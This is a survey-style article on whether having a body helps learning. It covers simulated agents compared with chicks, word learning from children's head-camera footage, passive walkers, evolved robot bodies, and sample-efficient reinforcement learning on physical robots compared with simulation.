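### Why agents that had to act did worse

In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023) put agents inside the virtual chamber and let them choose where to go. Each of the 312 agents had a simple simulated body with a camera on its head, and could move forwards or backwards and turn. They were trained by reinforcement learning over a million steps. Each agent generated its own reward for seeing things that were new or hard to predict, and received none for approaching the object.

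| Measure | Chicks | Simulated agents |
|---|---|---|
| Learned to prefer the familiar object to a blank screen | 100% | 37% |
| Average share of time spent near it in that test | 88% | 59% |
| Recognised it across new views | 87% | 5% |

A further 21% of the agents tended to approach the unfamiliar object, which looked more like what they had seen in training. Agents with identical networks, raised in identical rooms, also behaved very differently from one another, while most chicks behaved alike.

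Unlike the image networks, these agents interacted with their surroundings and generated their own data, yet they did much worse. The two tests had different requirements, however. A classifier can succeed if any part of the network's description of an image contains information about the object's identity, whereas an agent has to recognise the object, be motivated to stay near it and steer towards it, with no further training.

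Different motivations probably explain much of the gap between chicks and agents. A chick inherits a tendency to stay close to what it has imprinted on. The agents were rewarded for novelty, which gave them little reason to stay near a familiar object, except that its rocking made it the most changeable thing in an empty room. Their failure may therefore be due more to the choice of reward than to inefficient learning.

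Pak and colleagues doubt that the agents' vision was the problem, since Lee and colleagues' image networks had already learned to recognise the objects in the same chamber. But those networks had 18 layers and were trained specifically to describe images, whereas the agents processed images with only two convolutional layers, which learned from the novelty reward. Lee and colleagues had also removed every image that did not show the object, while the agents' input could include views of a blank wall.

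The chick studies therefore show that a network can learn to recognise an object from new angles without choosing its own views, and that a simulated body does not guarantee learning. They do not show whether choosing views would help. A fair test would give two identical networks the same visual training and let only one steer the camera, much as in the tandem experiments. Lee and colleagues name active exploration as a next step, as do Pandey and colleagues.

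### Learning words from a child's head camera

Researchers can record some of what a child sees, though they can't control all of it. For a collection called SAYCam, three children wore head cameras for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. The cameras recorded 472 hours of video.

In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a model on 61 hours of recordings from one of these children, less than 1% of the child's waking time over the recording period. The model learned to match each thing an adult said with a video frame from about the same moment. It had one network for words and another for images, which had first trained without words on the same child's video. In the test, the model had to choose which of four pictures matched a word such as "ball". It was right 61.6% of the time across 22 categories, where guessing would give 25%. CLIP, a much larger model trained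 on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the web, scored only 66.7% on the same test, partly because some of the pictures are ambiguous.

One child might have been an unusually good source of training data. In *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, Vong and Lake (2025) used automatic transcription to train a separate model on data from each of the three children, and tested each model on 41 categories with pictures from that child's videos. All three models did much better than chance. More data from the same child helped only slightly. Accuracy on the original 22 categories was 63.2% with about three and a half times as much data as in the 2024 study.

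The child with the lowest score often heard the parents discussing things that were out of view. Such mismatches are common. *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed recordings from 19 other children and found that, on average, only 12.64% of what was said closely matched what the child could see at the time. A child can follow a parent's gaze or point at something to hear its name, but these models have no way to get a clearer example.

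These models also learn differently from children. The 2024 model went through its data up to 400 times, in shuffled order. In *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model, BabyCL, on 221 hours of recordings from one child, in the order they were made. BabyCL, which could revisit earlier material, scored 43.4%, compared with 57.3% for a model trained the earlier way, on shuffled data. A model trained in order that could not revisit earlier material scored only 27.5%, barely better than guessing.

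BabyCL makes a single pass through its input stream, but it keeps up to 60% of the stream in memory and trains on stored moments repeatedly. When Jiang and colleagues cut this memory to a fifth of its size, accuracy fell by about six and a half points. Sleeping animals also seem to replay recent experience, so some repetition is reasonable, but a child cannot go back to hours of exact video.

Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues (2026), in *Objects Before Words*, instead built a system that divides each frame into separate objects and follows them briefly before linking them to words. Accuracy on 15 categories rose from 70.2% to 72.8%, with larger gains for things that are often small or partly hidden, such as hands and feet. The comparison uses only one training run of each model. The software that finds the objects had also been trained on millions of other images, so the system learned from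 much more than the child's video.

Unlike babies, all of these models also receive a transcript that already divides the speech into words. And choosing among four pictures is only a small part of knowing a word. Even so, the results are good evidence against the claim that a learner must act to connect words with objects, because the models began to make these connections from a few dozen hours of footage from someone else's point of view.

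### The same footage and intuitive physics

Before they are a year old, babies look longer when a solid object seems to vanish or jump from one place to another, which suggests that they expect objects to persist. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, asked whether a model could learn such expectations from SAYCam. They trained V-JEPA, a video model that learns by predicting hidden parts of a clip, on all 472 hours. They then tested it on IntPhys2, a set of paired computer-generated videos. One video in each pair shows something impossible, and a model passes if its prediction error is larger for that video.

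The model scored 50%, exactly what guessing would give. People score 96.44%.

| Model | Children's video | Test | Score | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vong and colleagues (2024) | 61 hours, child S | match a word to one of 4 pictures, 22 categories | 61.6% | 25% |
| Vong and Lake | up to 194 hours, child S | same task, 41 categories | 51% | 25% |
| Vong and Lake | up to 141 hours, child A | same task, 41 categories | 43% | 25% |
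| Vong and Lake | up to 137 hours, child Y | same task, 41 categories | 49% | 25% |
| BabyCL | 221 hours, child S, in order | same task, 22 categories | 43.4% | 25% |
| Su and colleagues | 472 hours, all three children | pick the impossible video | 50% | 50% |

(Different studies count the hours for child S differently.)

Su and colleagues suggest that children may learn physics by comparing what they see with how they have just moved, and that adding records of movement might help models. Their experiment does not test this, so it does not show that a model needs a body to learn physics, even if it can learn words by watching. A model trained on 128 hours of ordinary instructional videos scored 54%, and a larger one trained on more than 1.7 million hours, mostly from other people's cameras, scored 52%. Since all the models failed, the cause could be the kind of model or the scoring method,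 which Su and colleagues found to be very sensitive to noise. The amount of data could also matter. A baby has been awake for around 4,000 hours by its first birthday, more than eight times the length of the footage.

None of these models moved, but their training images came from a child who chose where to crawl, what to pick up and which way to turn. Such choices can make the images more useful for learning. In 2018 Sven Bambach and colleagues put head cameras on toddlers and parents as they played together with the same toys. Networks trained on the toddlers' views recognised the toys better than networks trained on the parents' views, apparently because toddlers hold toys close to their faces and turn them over, which produces large and varied images.

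A network that learns from this footage gets some of the benefit of a child's body without having one. It can't choose the next view to suit what it has yet to learn and, like the carried kitten, it isn't given information about which changes in the picture came from the child's movements and which from the world. Su and colleagues point to BabyView, the newer collection that Tan and colleagues used, as a possible improvement because it includes measurements of the camera's acceleration. These would help a model work out when the child's head had moved, but not how hard the child was pushing on a toy.

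## How the shape of a body changes the speed of learning

Most of the experiments so far treated a body as a source of data, but a body can also reduce how much there is to learn. An agent with stiff legs has to learn to sense each impact with the ground and relax its joints at the right moment. A springy leg gives way under the load and then pushes back without any command, so the agent needs no policy for landing, though it still has to learn when to push off and how hard. The placement of mass can have a similar effect, since an agent whose body swings upright when tipped doesn't have to learn how to right itself.

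### Walking without a controller

The passive walker is an extreme example of how a body's shape can reduce the need for control, since it has no motors or sensors. A small push starts it walking down a slight slope. It loses energy each time a foot lands and regains it by moving downhill. Small disturbances to its gait shrink over the next few steps. The idea came from children's walking toys, and the engineer Tad McGeer made it a subject of research around 1990.

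A passive walker, which gravity powers as it walks down a slope, rocks from side to side on level ground until it comes to rest. *Efficient Bipedal Robots Based on Passive-Dynamic Walkers* (Collins, Ruina and colleagues, 2005) describes three two-legged robots that use small power sources in place of gravity. The Cornell University robot senses only whether its feet are touching the ground, and its controller does little more than switch the ankle motors on and off once per step. For its weight and the distance it covers, it uses about as much energy as a person. The researchers estimated that Honda's humanoid Asimo, which controls all its joint angles continuously, used about sixteen times as much by the same measure.

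Tedrake, Zhang and Seung used another of the three robots, built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), to test whether this kind of body also makes learning faster. The robot, described in *Learning to Walk in 20 Minutes*, is 44 centimetres tall, with large curved feet, freely swinging hips and two motors in each ankle. When the motors hold their zero position, it walks down a ramp like the unpowered walker it was modelled on, so it could already walk downhill before it had learned anything. It had to learn to use its ankles to supply, on flat ground, the energy that gravity had supplied on the slope.

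The robot made small random changes to its policy at every step. Each time the left foot landed, it compared its motion with the same moment in the ramp gait. If the match was closer than expected, the robot shifted its policy in the direction of those changes. Otherwise, it shifted the policy the other way. The policy consisted of 35 numbers that set the command for one ankle based on how far the body was leaning sideways and how fast that lean was changing. The other ankle used a mirror image of this rule.

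Within a minute, the robot lifted its feet clear of the ground on nearly every step. It settled into a reliable gait within 20 minutes, or about 960 steps. Collins and colleagues give a shorter typical figure for the same robot, 10 minutes or about 600 steps. Learning also helped the robot recover from disturbances faster than its body did unaided. In unpowered walking on a ramp, the slowest-fading part of a disturbance shrank to 88% of its size from one measured step to the next, so about 28% of it would remain after ten steps. With the learned policy it shrank to 74%, which would leave about 5%. When the robot walked from tiles onto carpet, it adjusted within a dozen steps.

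*Stochastic policy gradient reinforcement learning on a simple 3D biped* (Tedrake, Zhang and Seung, 2004) attributes this speed to a drastic simplification of the learning problem as well as to the body. The designers chose the two measurements because their hand-written controllers had used them, and they left forward motion out of the learning. They also wrote a separate controller to restart the robot from varied positions.

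Some of these shortcuts were possible only because of the body. The robot could learn from one comparison per step because it already rocked in a regular rhythm. According to Tedrake and colleagues, the passive design also greatly increased the number of policies that would produce stable walking, so a learner making random changes was more likely to find one. But they did not try their method on a robot without this design, so we can't tell how much of the speed came from the body. The four-legged A1, which has motors at all twelve joints, later learned to walk in about the same time with a newer learning method. Tedrake and colleagues also doubted that their method would work as well on a robot with many more joints, where it would be harder to tell which change had improved the gait.

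A body's structure can also suggest how to divide up the learning. In *Legs that can walk*, researchers trained the legs of a simulated robot separately and then reattached them, after which the robot was stable enough to continue learning as a whole. This made an otherwise intractable walking problem learnable. The benefit came from dividing the problem, and a learner could use the same approach on any problem with nearly independent parts.

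### Measuring what the controller must supply

If a good body relieves its controller of some work, it should be possible to measure how much. Polani (2011), in *An Informational Perspective on How the Embodiment Can Relieve Cognitive Burden*, proposes counting the information an agent must use about its situation $s$ to choose its action $a$:

$$I(S;A) = \sum_{s} p(s) \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s)\, \log_2 \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{p(a)}$$

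Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy chooses $a$ in situation $s$, and $p(a)$ is how often it chooses $a$ overall. An agent that behaves the same way in every situation, such as an unpowered walker, would score zero. For a given task, Polani looks for the policy with the lowest score among those that perform equally well.

One of Polani's examples is an agent on an 11 by 11 grid that can move north, south, east or west and has to reach a goal in as few moves as possible. If the goal is in the north-east corner, north and east are equally good from most cells, so the agent can choose either at random. It needs information only in the 20 other cells along the north and east edges, where choosing between the two takes one bit. If the agent is equally likely to be in any cell, the average is $20/121$, or about 0.17 bits per move. If the goal is in the centre, the agent needs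 one bit in 100 cells and two bits in the 20 cells directly in line with the goal, for an average of about 1.16 bits per move.

Polani uses "embodiment" to mean the way an agent is linked to its environment, and changing that link alone can change how much information the agent needs. If the controls were scrambled differently in each cell, so that a command that moved the agent north in one cell moved it west in another, the agent would need at least about 1.16 bits of information about its location, even with the goal in the corner. That is seven times as much as before.

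This measures how hard a policy is to carry out, which may differ from how hard it is to learn. Polani deliberately leaves out the difficulty of learning and computes the policies with full knowledge of the grid. For example, entering the same four-digit code every time requires no information about the situation, but discovering the code may take thousands of attempts. Researchers have to train an agent with a given body to find out whether that body speeds up learning.

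### Evolving bodies for learners

Gupta, Savarese and colleagues (2021), in *Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution*, studied how body shape affects the speed of learning in thousands of simulated bodies. Each has a sphere for a head and up to ten cylindrical limbs, connected by motorised hinges. The left and right sides always match, which makes sideways balance easier to learn. These rules still allow about $10^{18}$ different bodies.

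Each run began with 576 random bodies. Every body got a new neural network and five million steps of reinforcement learning, and its average reward near the end of training determined its fitness. The program then repeatedly drew four bodies at random and made a mutated copy of the fittest. A mutation could add or remove limbs, change their length or density, or alter the range and strength of a joint. The copy did not inherit the trained network, so it had to learn to control its body from scratch. Each new body replaced the oldest one in the population, regardless of fitness. A run included about 4,000 bodies over an average of ten generations and took less than 16 hours on 1,152 processors.

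Gupta and colleagues ran this process three times in each of three environments. In the simplest, the agents had to move forwards as fast as possible over flat ground. The next added hills, steps and rubble, rearranged for every attempt. In the hardest, the agents had to cross this kind of varied ground while moving a small box to a target. Successful bodies had two, three or four legs, with or without arms. Some bodies from flat ground moved by falling forwards and catching themselves on a single limb attached to the head. Similar bodies from rough ground had two head limbs, which made them steadier, and the box-movers developed pincer-like arms that reached forward.

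The researchers then took the ten best bodies from each environment and trained new controllers for them on eight other tasks, five times per task. Four tested agility, for example by having the agent run back and forth or find its way through obstacles. Two tested stability on slopes and hills, and two involved moving a ball or pushing a box uphill.

| Environment in which the bodies evolved | Results on the new tasks, compared with bodies from flat ground |
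|---|---|
| Hills, steps and rubble | better on five of the six agility and stability tasks, similar at moving objects |
| Hills, steps and rubble, with a box to move | better on seven of the eight tasks |

With one million training steps instead of five million, the differences were larger, and both groups from rough ground did better than the flat-ground group on all the tasks. Every body learned by the same method, so the difference must come from the bodies. Bodies with pincers were good at pushing a box uphill, as expected. More interestingly, they also had an advantage in the agility and stability tasks, which involved no box.

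### Later generations learn faster

In the 1890s, the American psychologist James Mark Baldwin suggested how learning might influence evolution even if parents cannot pass on what they have learned. If an animal that takes too long to learn to walk is likely to die, natural selection will favour inherited traits that speed up the learning. Over many generations, a skill that ancestors learned slowly may become almost innate. When the inherited trait is body shape, researchers call this a *morphological Baldwin effect*.

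Gupta and colleagues traced the ancestry of the 100 best bodies from each environment and counted how many training steps each generation needed to reach a performance level that only the top quarter of the original population had reached. The average fell by half within ten generations. In one lineage on flat ground, the eighth-generation body matched its first ancestor's final performance with a fifth of the training, and it ended up performing twice as well. The program selected bodies only for their performance at the end of training, so it never directly rewarded fast learning.

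Part of the speed-up may only reflect bodies that can reach higher scores. Suppose two learners start at zero and each close half of the remaining gap to their maximum score with every million steps. If one can reach at most 100 points, it needs two million steps to get to 75. If the other can reach 200 because of its body, it gets to 75 in about 0.7 million steps, although its learning curve has the same shape. The second learner is more sample efficient, but the number of steps to a fixed score does not show whether its body made control easier to learn or only let the robot move faster once it had learned.

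The preprint by Gupta and colleagues (2021) called this the first demonstration of a morphological Baldwin effect. The published version instead acknowledges earlier work on soft robots, *How morphological development can guide evolution* (Kriegman, Cheney and Bongard, 2017). That study's simulated robots were each made of 48 elastic cubes and lived for ten seconds. Some changed shape and control during their lives according to a plan fixed at birth. In the successful lines, later generations were born with a good body shape and changed it less and less, while their control remained free to change. The result concerns growth rather than learning, because the robots did not learn from experience.

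Another test by Kriegman and colleagues suggests how a body could make learning easier. They took the best robots and made 1,000 random changes to their controllers, one after another. Most of the robots that had evolved with changing bodies could still move well at the end, while those that had evolved with unchanging bodies typically stopped moving after the first change. When a body works with many different controllers, a learner has many good ones to find. Tedrake and colleagues explained part of their robot's success in the same way.

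### Stability and energy

Gupta and colleagues suggest that the bodies they evolved became easier to control because they grew more stable and more energy efficient. They called a body stable if its head was still above half its starting height after 400 time steps without any control. The proportion of stable bodies rose over the generations and was higher on rough ground than on flat ground. Stability could help learning because an attempt ended whenever the head dropped below half its starting height, so a body that toppled at once would have spent much of its early training on the first moments of a fall.

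The evidence on energy is harder to interpret. The preprint defines the *cost of work* as

$$\text{cost of work} = \frac{E}{M g r}$$

where $E$ is the energy used, $M$ the body's mass, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity and $r$ the reward earned. This cost fell over the generations, although selection ignored energy use. Within any one generation, bodies with a lower cost performed better and learned faster. But the reward is in the denominator, so a body that earns more automatically has a lower cost unless it also uses more energy. Some of the link between efficiency and performance therefore comes from the definition, and perhaps some of the link with learning speed too, since bodies that perform well also tend to reach the target early. A stronger test would change a body's stability or efficiency directly and leave the rest of it alone.

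### How much a body gains from learning

A group at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam uses a different measure, the *learning delta*, which is a robot's performance after learning minus its performance before. Luo, Stuurman and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Effects of Learning in Morphologically Evolving Robot Systems* that the learning delta measures how well a body supports learning the task it evolved for, whereas Gupta and colleagues tested new tasks. The Amsterdam robots are simulated assemblies of blocks and hinges, and their offspring inherit a controller as well as a body. The learning delta grew over 30 generations of robots that had to move towards targets.

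The controllers evolved too, so they might have caused the growth. In *Lamarck's Revenge*, Luo, Miras and colleagues (2023) checked this by letting controllers evolve and learn in random, fixed bodies. The average gain from learning was about 14 times as large in evolving bodies as in fixed ones. It was about 20 times as large in a second version, where offspring also inherited what their parents had learned.

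Evolving bodies clearly helped, but these ratios are large partly because the fixed bodies gained so little. The fixed bodies were assembled at random, and some may have been unable to move well under any controller. A body designed by an engineer would have been a tougher comparison. Letting offspring inherit learned control also helped. With it, the population needed only about half as many generations to reach the final performance of the version without it.

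### The price of a good body

Gupta and colleagues halved the learning time of later generations, but one run of the search for those bodies trained 4,000 bodies for five million steps each, or 20 billion steps in total. If a good body saves at most half of a five-million-step training run, it would take at least 8,000 later runs to save as many steps as the search used. That may be worthwhile for a manufacturer that expects to train many copies of a robot on many tasks. Pretraining involves the same trade, since it uses a lot of computation once so that each later task needs less. Human designers can also avoid the search by working out the mechanics themselves, as the builders of passive walkers did.

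The search would be much slower with physical robots. Luo and colleagues give an example in which building a robot takes 12 hours, installing a new controller takes 10 seconds and each test takes a minute. Trying 1,000 new bodies would then take about 501 days, while trying 1,000 controllers in an existing body would take less than a day.

A search may also produce a body that is poorly suited to tasks other than the one it was selected for. Luo, Zeeuwe and Eiben (2021), in *Gait-learning with morphologically evolving robots generated by L-system*, selected robots only for speed, in any direction, and most evolved towards a single long limb, like a snake. An earlier study they cite penalised this shape and got robots with several limbs, which were much slower. When Luo and colleagues instead selected for movement towards targets in three directions, robots that evolved without learning were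 still snake-like, but those that could learn had more limbs and were more symmetrical. The best body therefore depended on both the task and what the controller could learn.

None of these studies tested whether the snakes could push a box, so the snakes are clearer evidence of specialisation than of its cost. Gupta and colleagues' flat-ground bodies are better evidence of a cost, because they had evolved for the simplest task and were worse at nearly everything else. Learned control can be specialised too. In Kriegman and colleagues' experiments, a few random changes to a robot's body were usually enough to stop it moving, even if it had tolerated 1,000 changes to its controller. Babies had a milder form of this problem when they began to walk and had to learn about slopes again.

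### Bodies compared with other bodies

Stanford HAI's *How Bodies Get Smarts* (2021), an article from Gupta and colleagues' own university, says their findings suggest that embodiment is key to the evolution of intelligence. The experiments support the narrower conclusion that some bodies make it easier than others to learn to move and to push things. Every learner in these experiments and in the Amsterdam and MIT studies had a body, so none of this work can show that an agent with a body learns faster than one without.

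In some of the tasks, having a body was a large part of the difficulty. To reach a random point on flat ground, one of Gupta and colleagues' agents first had to learn to coordinate about 16 joint movements without falling over. A cursor on a screen can go straight to the point, as Polani's agent can on its grid. A stable body with well-placed limbs makes the task easier, but mostly by simplifying balance and coordination, which a cursor doesn't need. An agent that must move real objects does need them, and good mechanics can save it a lot of practice. None of these studies tested whether such a body also helps an agent learn anything besides movement, such as the names of the objects it pushes.

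## Robots that learn by trial and error on their own hardware

A well-designed body leaves a robot less to learn, but a physical robot still has to practise, and it can do so only in real time. The MIT biped needed 20 minutes because it could almost walk before it started learning. An ordinary four-legged robot with two motors in each leg once took about 160,000 movements, or two hours, to learn to walk forward. Researchers have since cut that time mainly by changing the learning method so that the robot learns more from each movement.

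### Using each movement many times

The physical A1 that walked after fewer than 20,000 samples had three motors in each leg and no special mechanics. Smith and colleagues trained it with an *actor-critic* method, which uses two neural networks. The critic estimates the value of each action, as the Atari players' networks did. The actor is the policy, and it learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. Training went as follows:

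1. For the first minute, the robot made 1,000 random movements. A computer stored each one with the situation before it, the reward and the situation after it.
2. The actor then chose target angles for the twelve joints, and the robot moved.
3. In the twentieth of a second before the next movement, the computer drew stored movements at random and updated the critic twenty times. The updates used bootstrapping, with the actor choosing the next action whose estimated value went into each target.
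4. The computer adjusted the actor once, and the robot went back to step 2.

Reusing each stored movement for many updates saves samples. The critic can still learn from a stumble in the third minute when it revisits it in the tenth, because by then it has a better estimate of what usually follows a stumble. But a critic trained so often on so little data may overestimate some actions, as the passive Atari players did. Smith and colleagues reduced this overestimation with layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network within a standard range. In their simulations, a plain critic with twenty updates per movement needed about 30,000 samples to reach the target speed. Several ways of stabilising the critic lowered that number, and layer normalisation worked best.

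After five minutes the physical robot was inching forward unsteadily. After ten it took large steps but could not keep its balance, and after fifteen it had learned to take more cautious steps and stay upright. All four training runs on flat ground succeeded. The robot also learned to walk from scratch on each of four other surfaces: a foam mattress, a lawn, a hiking trail and a bed of bark about 30 centimetres deep. Its first random movements in the bark dug it in, and it had to learn to kick its front legs up to get out.

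Some problems appeared only on the real robot. In early trials it dived onto its head because its reward counted falling forwards as fast forward movement, so Smith and colleagues had to measure speed along the ground instead. They also replaced the default posture they had used in simulation with one that led to fewer failures on the real robot.

### Practising inside a learned model

In *DayDreamer*, Wu and colleagues gave a physical A1 a harder task. It started on its back and had no ready-made policy for getting up. Their method, Dreamer, also stores the robot's experience, but uses it to train a world model. One network compresses the sensor readings into a short code, another predicts the next code from the current one and a proposed action, and a third predicts the reward. The policy practises inside this model, starting from recorded situations and trying out thousands of imagined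 moves at once. The moves come in sequences of 16, and each sequence would take the robot less than a second. A critic estimates the reward beyond the end of each sequence. The robot keeps moving under the latest policy while this happens, and Dreamer uses the new recordings to correct the model.

A world model can estimate the results of actions the robot never tried, whereas a recorded movement shows only the result of the action taken. Making these estimates takes computation instead of robot time. The A1 robot rolled off its back within five minutes, stood up about 20 minutes later and was walking after an hour. Wu and colleagues then kept knocking it over with a pole. Within ten more minutes of learning, it could withstand light pushes and quickly roll back onto its feet after hard ones.

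The standard method that only learned to roll over in the same hour had no world model, but this does not show that a world model is necessary. Smith and colleagues' robot also had none, and it learned to walk with fewer samples by updating its critic more often, though its task was easier because a separate policy stood it up after each fall. Wu and colleagues also trained a small wheeled robot to drive to a fixed spot using camera images. On that task, a method without a world model did about as well as Dreamer after two hours.

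The world model made a bigger difference for robot arms. An arm that moved balls between two bins earned a reward only for grasping a ball and for dropping it in the other bin. After eight hours it moved 2.5 balls a minute, close to the speed of a person steering it with a joystick. Two methods without a world model learned only to pick a ball up and drop it straight back. A second arm, tested near large windows, got much worse when the sun rose and cast shadows, but recovered after about five more hours of practice.

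### Imagined attempts that stay close to real ones

*WorldSample* (Xue, Xu and colleagues, 2026) generated only small variations on a robot arm's real attempts, to keep the policy from exploiting mistakes in its world model. After a real attempt, the software slightly altered the recorded actions. A video model predicted what the cameras would have shown, and another model classified the altered attempt as a success or failure. The software kept a balance of generated successes and failures so that the critic would not overestimate how well actions would turn out, and it used fewer generated attempts while the policy's choice of actions was still uncertain.

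Xue and colleagues compared this with a method that learned only from real experience. Both methods started with 20 human demonstrations of each task and let a person take over when the robot went wrong.

| Task | Real attempts only | With imagined variations |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a block into a hole | 63% success, 40,000 steps, 60 minutes | 95% success, 10,000 steps, 30 minutes |
| Move a ring from one peg to another | 10% success, 96,000 steps, 140 minutes | 42% success, 40,000 steps, 120 minutes |
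| Average of five tasks | 56% success, 56,000 steps, 83 minutes | 82% success, 23,000 steps, 64 minutes |

The average number of training steps fell by 59%, but training time fell by only 23%. Xue and colleagues treat the 23% as the saving in physical interaction, and that figure matters for wear and supervision. The higher success rate is more impressive.

Real attempts remained important. A policy that practised only on attempts generated by the same video model succeeded 69% of the time and took about nine hours to train. The video model also needed the robot's own data, since training on human demonstrations alone barely improved the accuracy of its predicted images. Training on the robot's own attempts, which included failures and recoveries, made the squared error about 65 times smaller than training on demonstrations alone. Part of this gain may come from testing the model on recordings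 of similar attempts, but the result fits earlier evidence that expert demonstrations cover too few situations.

### A ball that goes out of sight

The walking A1 could always sense its own joints, but a robot that plays football often loses sight of the ball. Gao, Anilkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates*, trained a small humanoid robot, the NAO, to dribble a ball into a goal using only its own sensors. An existing program controlled the robot's steps, and the learned policy chose how fast to move forwards, move sideways and turn.

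Gao and colleagues gave the policy a memory that predicts where the ball is. While the ball is out of view, the memory updates its prediction using the robot's own movement. It corrects the prediction only when the camera detects the ball again. During training, the software also hid some recorded sightings from the memory and scored the memory's predictions against them.

The robot had a memory that learned by predicting the ball, and it trained on 50 demonstrations and 7,000 actions of its own. It scored its first goal after ten minutes and had scored nine after 62 minutes. A policy without memory scored none, and neither did one that only copied the demonstrations. With a simpler memory that did not learn by prediction, the robot scored four goals, but that run used its 7,000 actions in about 40 minutes, by which time the robot with the predictive memory had scored five. The predictive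 memory therefore did much better per action but only slightly better per minute, and this comparison rests on one training run each. In simulation, where Gao and colleagues ran each method five times, both kinds of memory did far better than none. The predictive one learned faster, but the other had caught up by the end.

Memory was useful because the physical robot sometimes failed to see the ball. The robot also needed a person to put it and the ball back in place after every attempt.

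### Spending the operator's time where the robot fails

If a person has to place the objects anyway, that person can choose where the next attempt begins. Ankile, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Mulligan*, point out that failures often cluster. One of their policies succeeded 86% of the time, and 95% of its failures came from a quarter of the starting positions. If all positions are equally likely, the failure rate in that difficult quarter is

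$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.14}{0.25} \approx 53\%,$$

compared with about 1% elsewhere. Fifty attempts from random positions would produce about seven failures to learn from, while fifty from the difficult quarter would produce about 27. This is the same advantage that a learner gets from choosing where to push a box, except that a person makes the choice.

In the first round, an operator demonstrates the task from evenly spread positions. In each later round, the robot first makes 50 attempts without help. The operator then has it try again from positions where it failed, uses positions far from any tried so far for the remaining attempts, and takes over when the robot goes wrong. Taking over teaches the robot to recover from a mistake but not to avoid it. So if the robot drops a nut on the way to a peg, for example, the operator may finish the job, put everything back and demonstrate the whole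 task without dropping the nut.

Ankile and colleagues tested choosing the starting positions, rather than picking them at random, on a robot arm that inserted a pen into a holder, put a nut on a peg and pressed a cable into two clips. Final success rates were 34, 10 and 16 percentage points higher than with a version of DAgger that started from random positions. The new system also had a critic that learned from failures, so not all of the gain came from choosing positions. In simulation, choosing better positions helped even when the learning method stayed the same.

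Their simulations also suggest that learning within an hour on hardware may depend on a narrow task. The method that Xue and colleagues used as their baseline succeeded 94% of the time at fitting a square nut on a peg when the peg stayed put and the nut's position varied little, but 2% of the time when both positions varied widely. Xue and colleagues likewise trained each task in a relatively fixed scene.

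Ankile and colleagues found that the robot's own attempts were more useful for training the critic, which chose among actions the policy proposed, than as examples for the policy to copy. When they added the robot's successful movements to the human examples that the policy copied, its success rate in simulation fell by 3.4 percentage points.

### Thousands of simulated robots

The rival approach is to train a policy on simulated copies of a robot and then load it into the real one. Clock time depends on how many samples the learner needs, $N$, and how many it can collect per second, $f$:

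$$t = \frac{N}{f}$$

Simulation is therefore faster if it speeds up data collection by more than it increases the number of samples needed. In 2021, Kumar and colleagues trained a simulated A1 to walk on many kinds of ground, which took 1.2 billion samples and 24 hours, according to Smith and colleagues. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues, 2026) compares learning in an ordinary simulation with learning on physical equipment, using the same learning method and number of steps. The learner played the Atari game *Breakout*. In the physical version, a camera filmed a screen and an electronic device sent key presses to a second computer.

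| Training run | Samples | Clock time | Samples per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical A1 (Smith and colleagues) | under 20,000 | 20 minutes | about 17 |
| Simulated ANYmal (Rudin and colleagues) | 147 million | under 20 minutes | over 120,000 |
| Simulated A1 (Kumar and colleagues) | 1.2 billion | 24 hours | about 14,000 |
| *Breakout* on physical equipment (Zhou and colleagues) | 10 million | 19.1 days | about 6 |
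| *Breakout* in simulation (Zhou and colleagues) | 10 million | 0.3 days | about 390 |

Kumar and colleagues' simulator collected samples about 800 times as fast as the physical A1, but their learner used 60,000 times as many, so training took 72 times as long. Rudin and colleagues collected samples over 7,000 times as fast as the physical A1, so their training took about as long as the physical robot's despite using more samples. Both results are from 2021, and simulated training has become faster since. Seo and colleagues, for example, trained a humanoid in a quarter of an hour.

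The difference in the number of samples comes mostly from the learning method, not from whether the body is physical. When Smith and colleagues trained a simulated A1 with the same kind of method they used on the real robot, it also learned from tens of thousands of samples.

Physical robots are at a great disadvantage when a task needs many samples. Zhou and colleagues' physical equipment took 64 times as long as the simulation to collect 10 million samples. Even the A1, at 17 samples a second, would need a week of continuous running to collect that many. OpenAI's robot hand learned to solve a Rubik's cube from 13,000 years of simulated experience, which took several months to generate. Running several robots at once speeds up collection, but each one costs money. A team from Google and the University of California, Berkeley, used seven robots to collect 580,000 grasps.

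### What the simulator leaves out

Zhou and colleagues also moved the player they had trained in simulation to the physical equipment. On a scale where random play scores 0 and an average person scores 1, its score fell from 11.6 in simulation to 0.02 on the equipment. The player that had trained on the equipment for 19 days scored 0.49.

The change in images alone was enough to cause the collapse. The simulation-trained player did no better when a camera supplied the picture but the rest of the simulation stayed the same. It had learned from perfect images taken directly from the game, whereas the camera added blur, reflections and flicker. Roboticists usually prepare a policy for such differences by varying the simulation during training, so this result shows only that a policy can fail without such preparation.

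Another difference is that a simulated game normally waits for the player to choose an action, while a physical one keeps going. In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) measured the response delay of a robot that watches a screen and moves a real joystick with three motors. About 165 milliseconds passed between a signal appearing on the screen and the joystick responding, not counting the time a neural network takes to choose an action. That is similar to a person's reaction time. A policy that learns on the robot is subject to this delay from the start and can learn to act early.

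Javed and colleagues trained policies for six hours on each of six games, then tested them on a second robot and joystick of identical design. All six policies did worse. In *Pong*, the policy moved the paddle the right way but kept narrowly missing the ball. In two of the games, the learner continued to practise on the second robot, and its play improved. Learning on hardware can therefore fit a policy to one machine, including its unintended differences from others of the same design. A simulator built from the design drawings could not reproduce those differences, though training on many slightly different simulated robots might make a policy less sensitive to them.

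Contact is often even harder to simulate. One of Wu and colleagues' robot arms moved a soft object tied to its gripper with string. A simulator would have had to model both the object and the string accurately. The physical arm practised with the real ones, and sometimes learned to use the string to pull the object out of a corner before grasping it.

### What hardware costs

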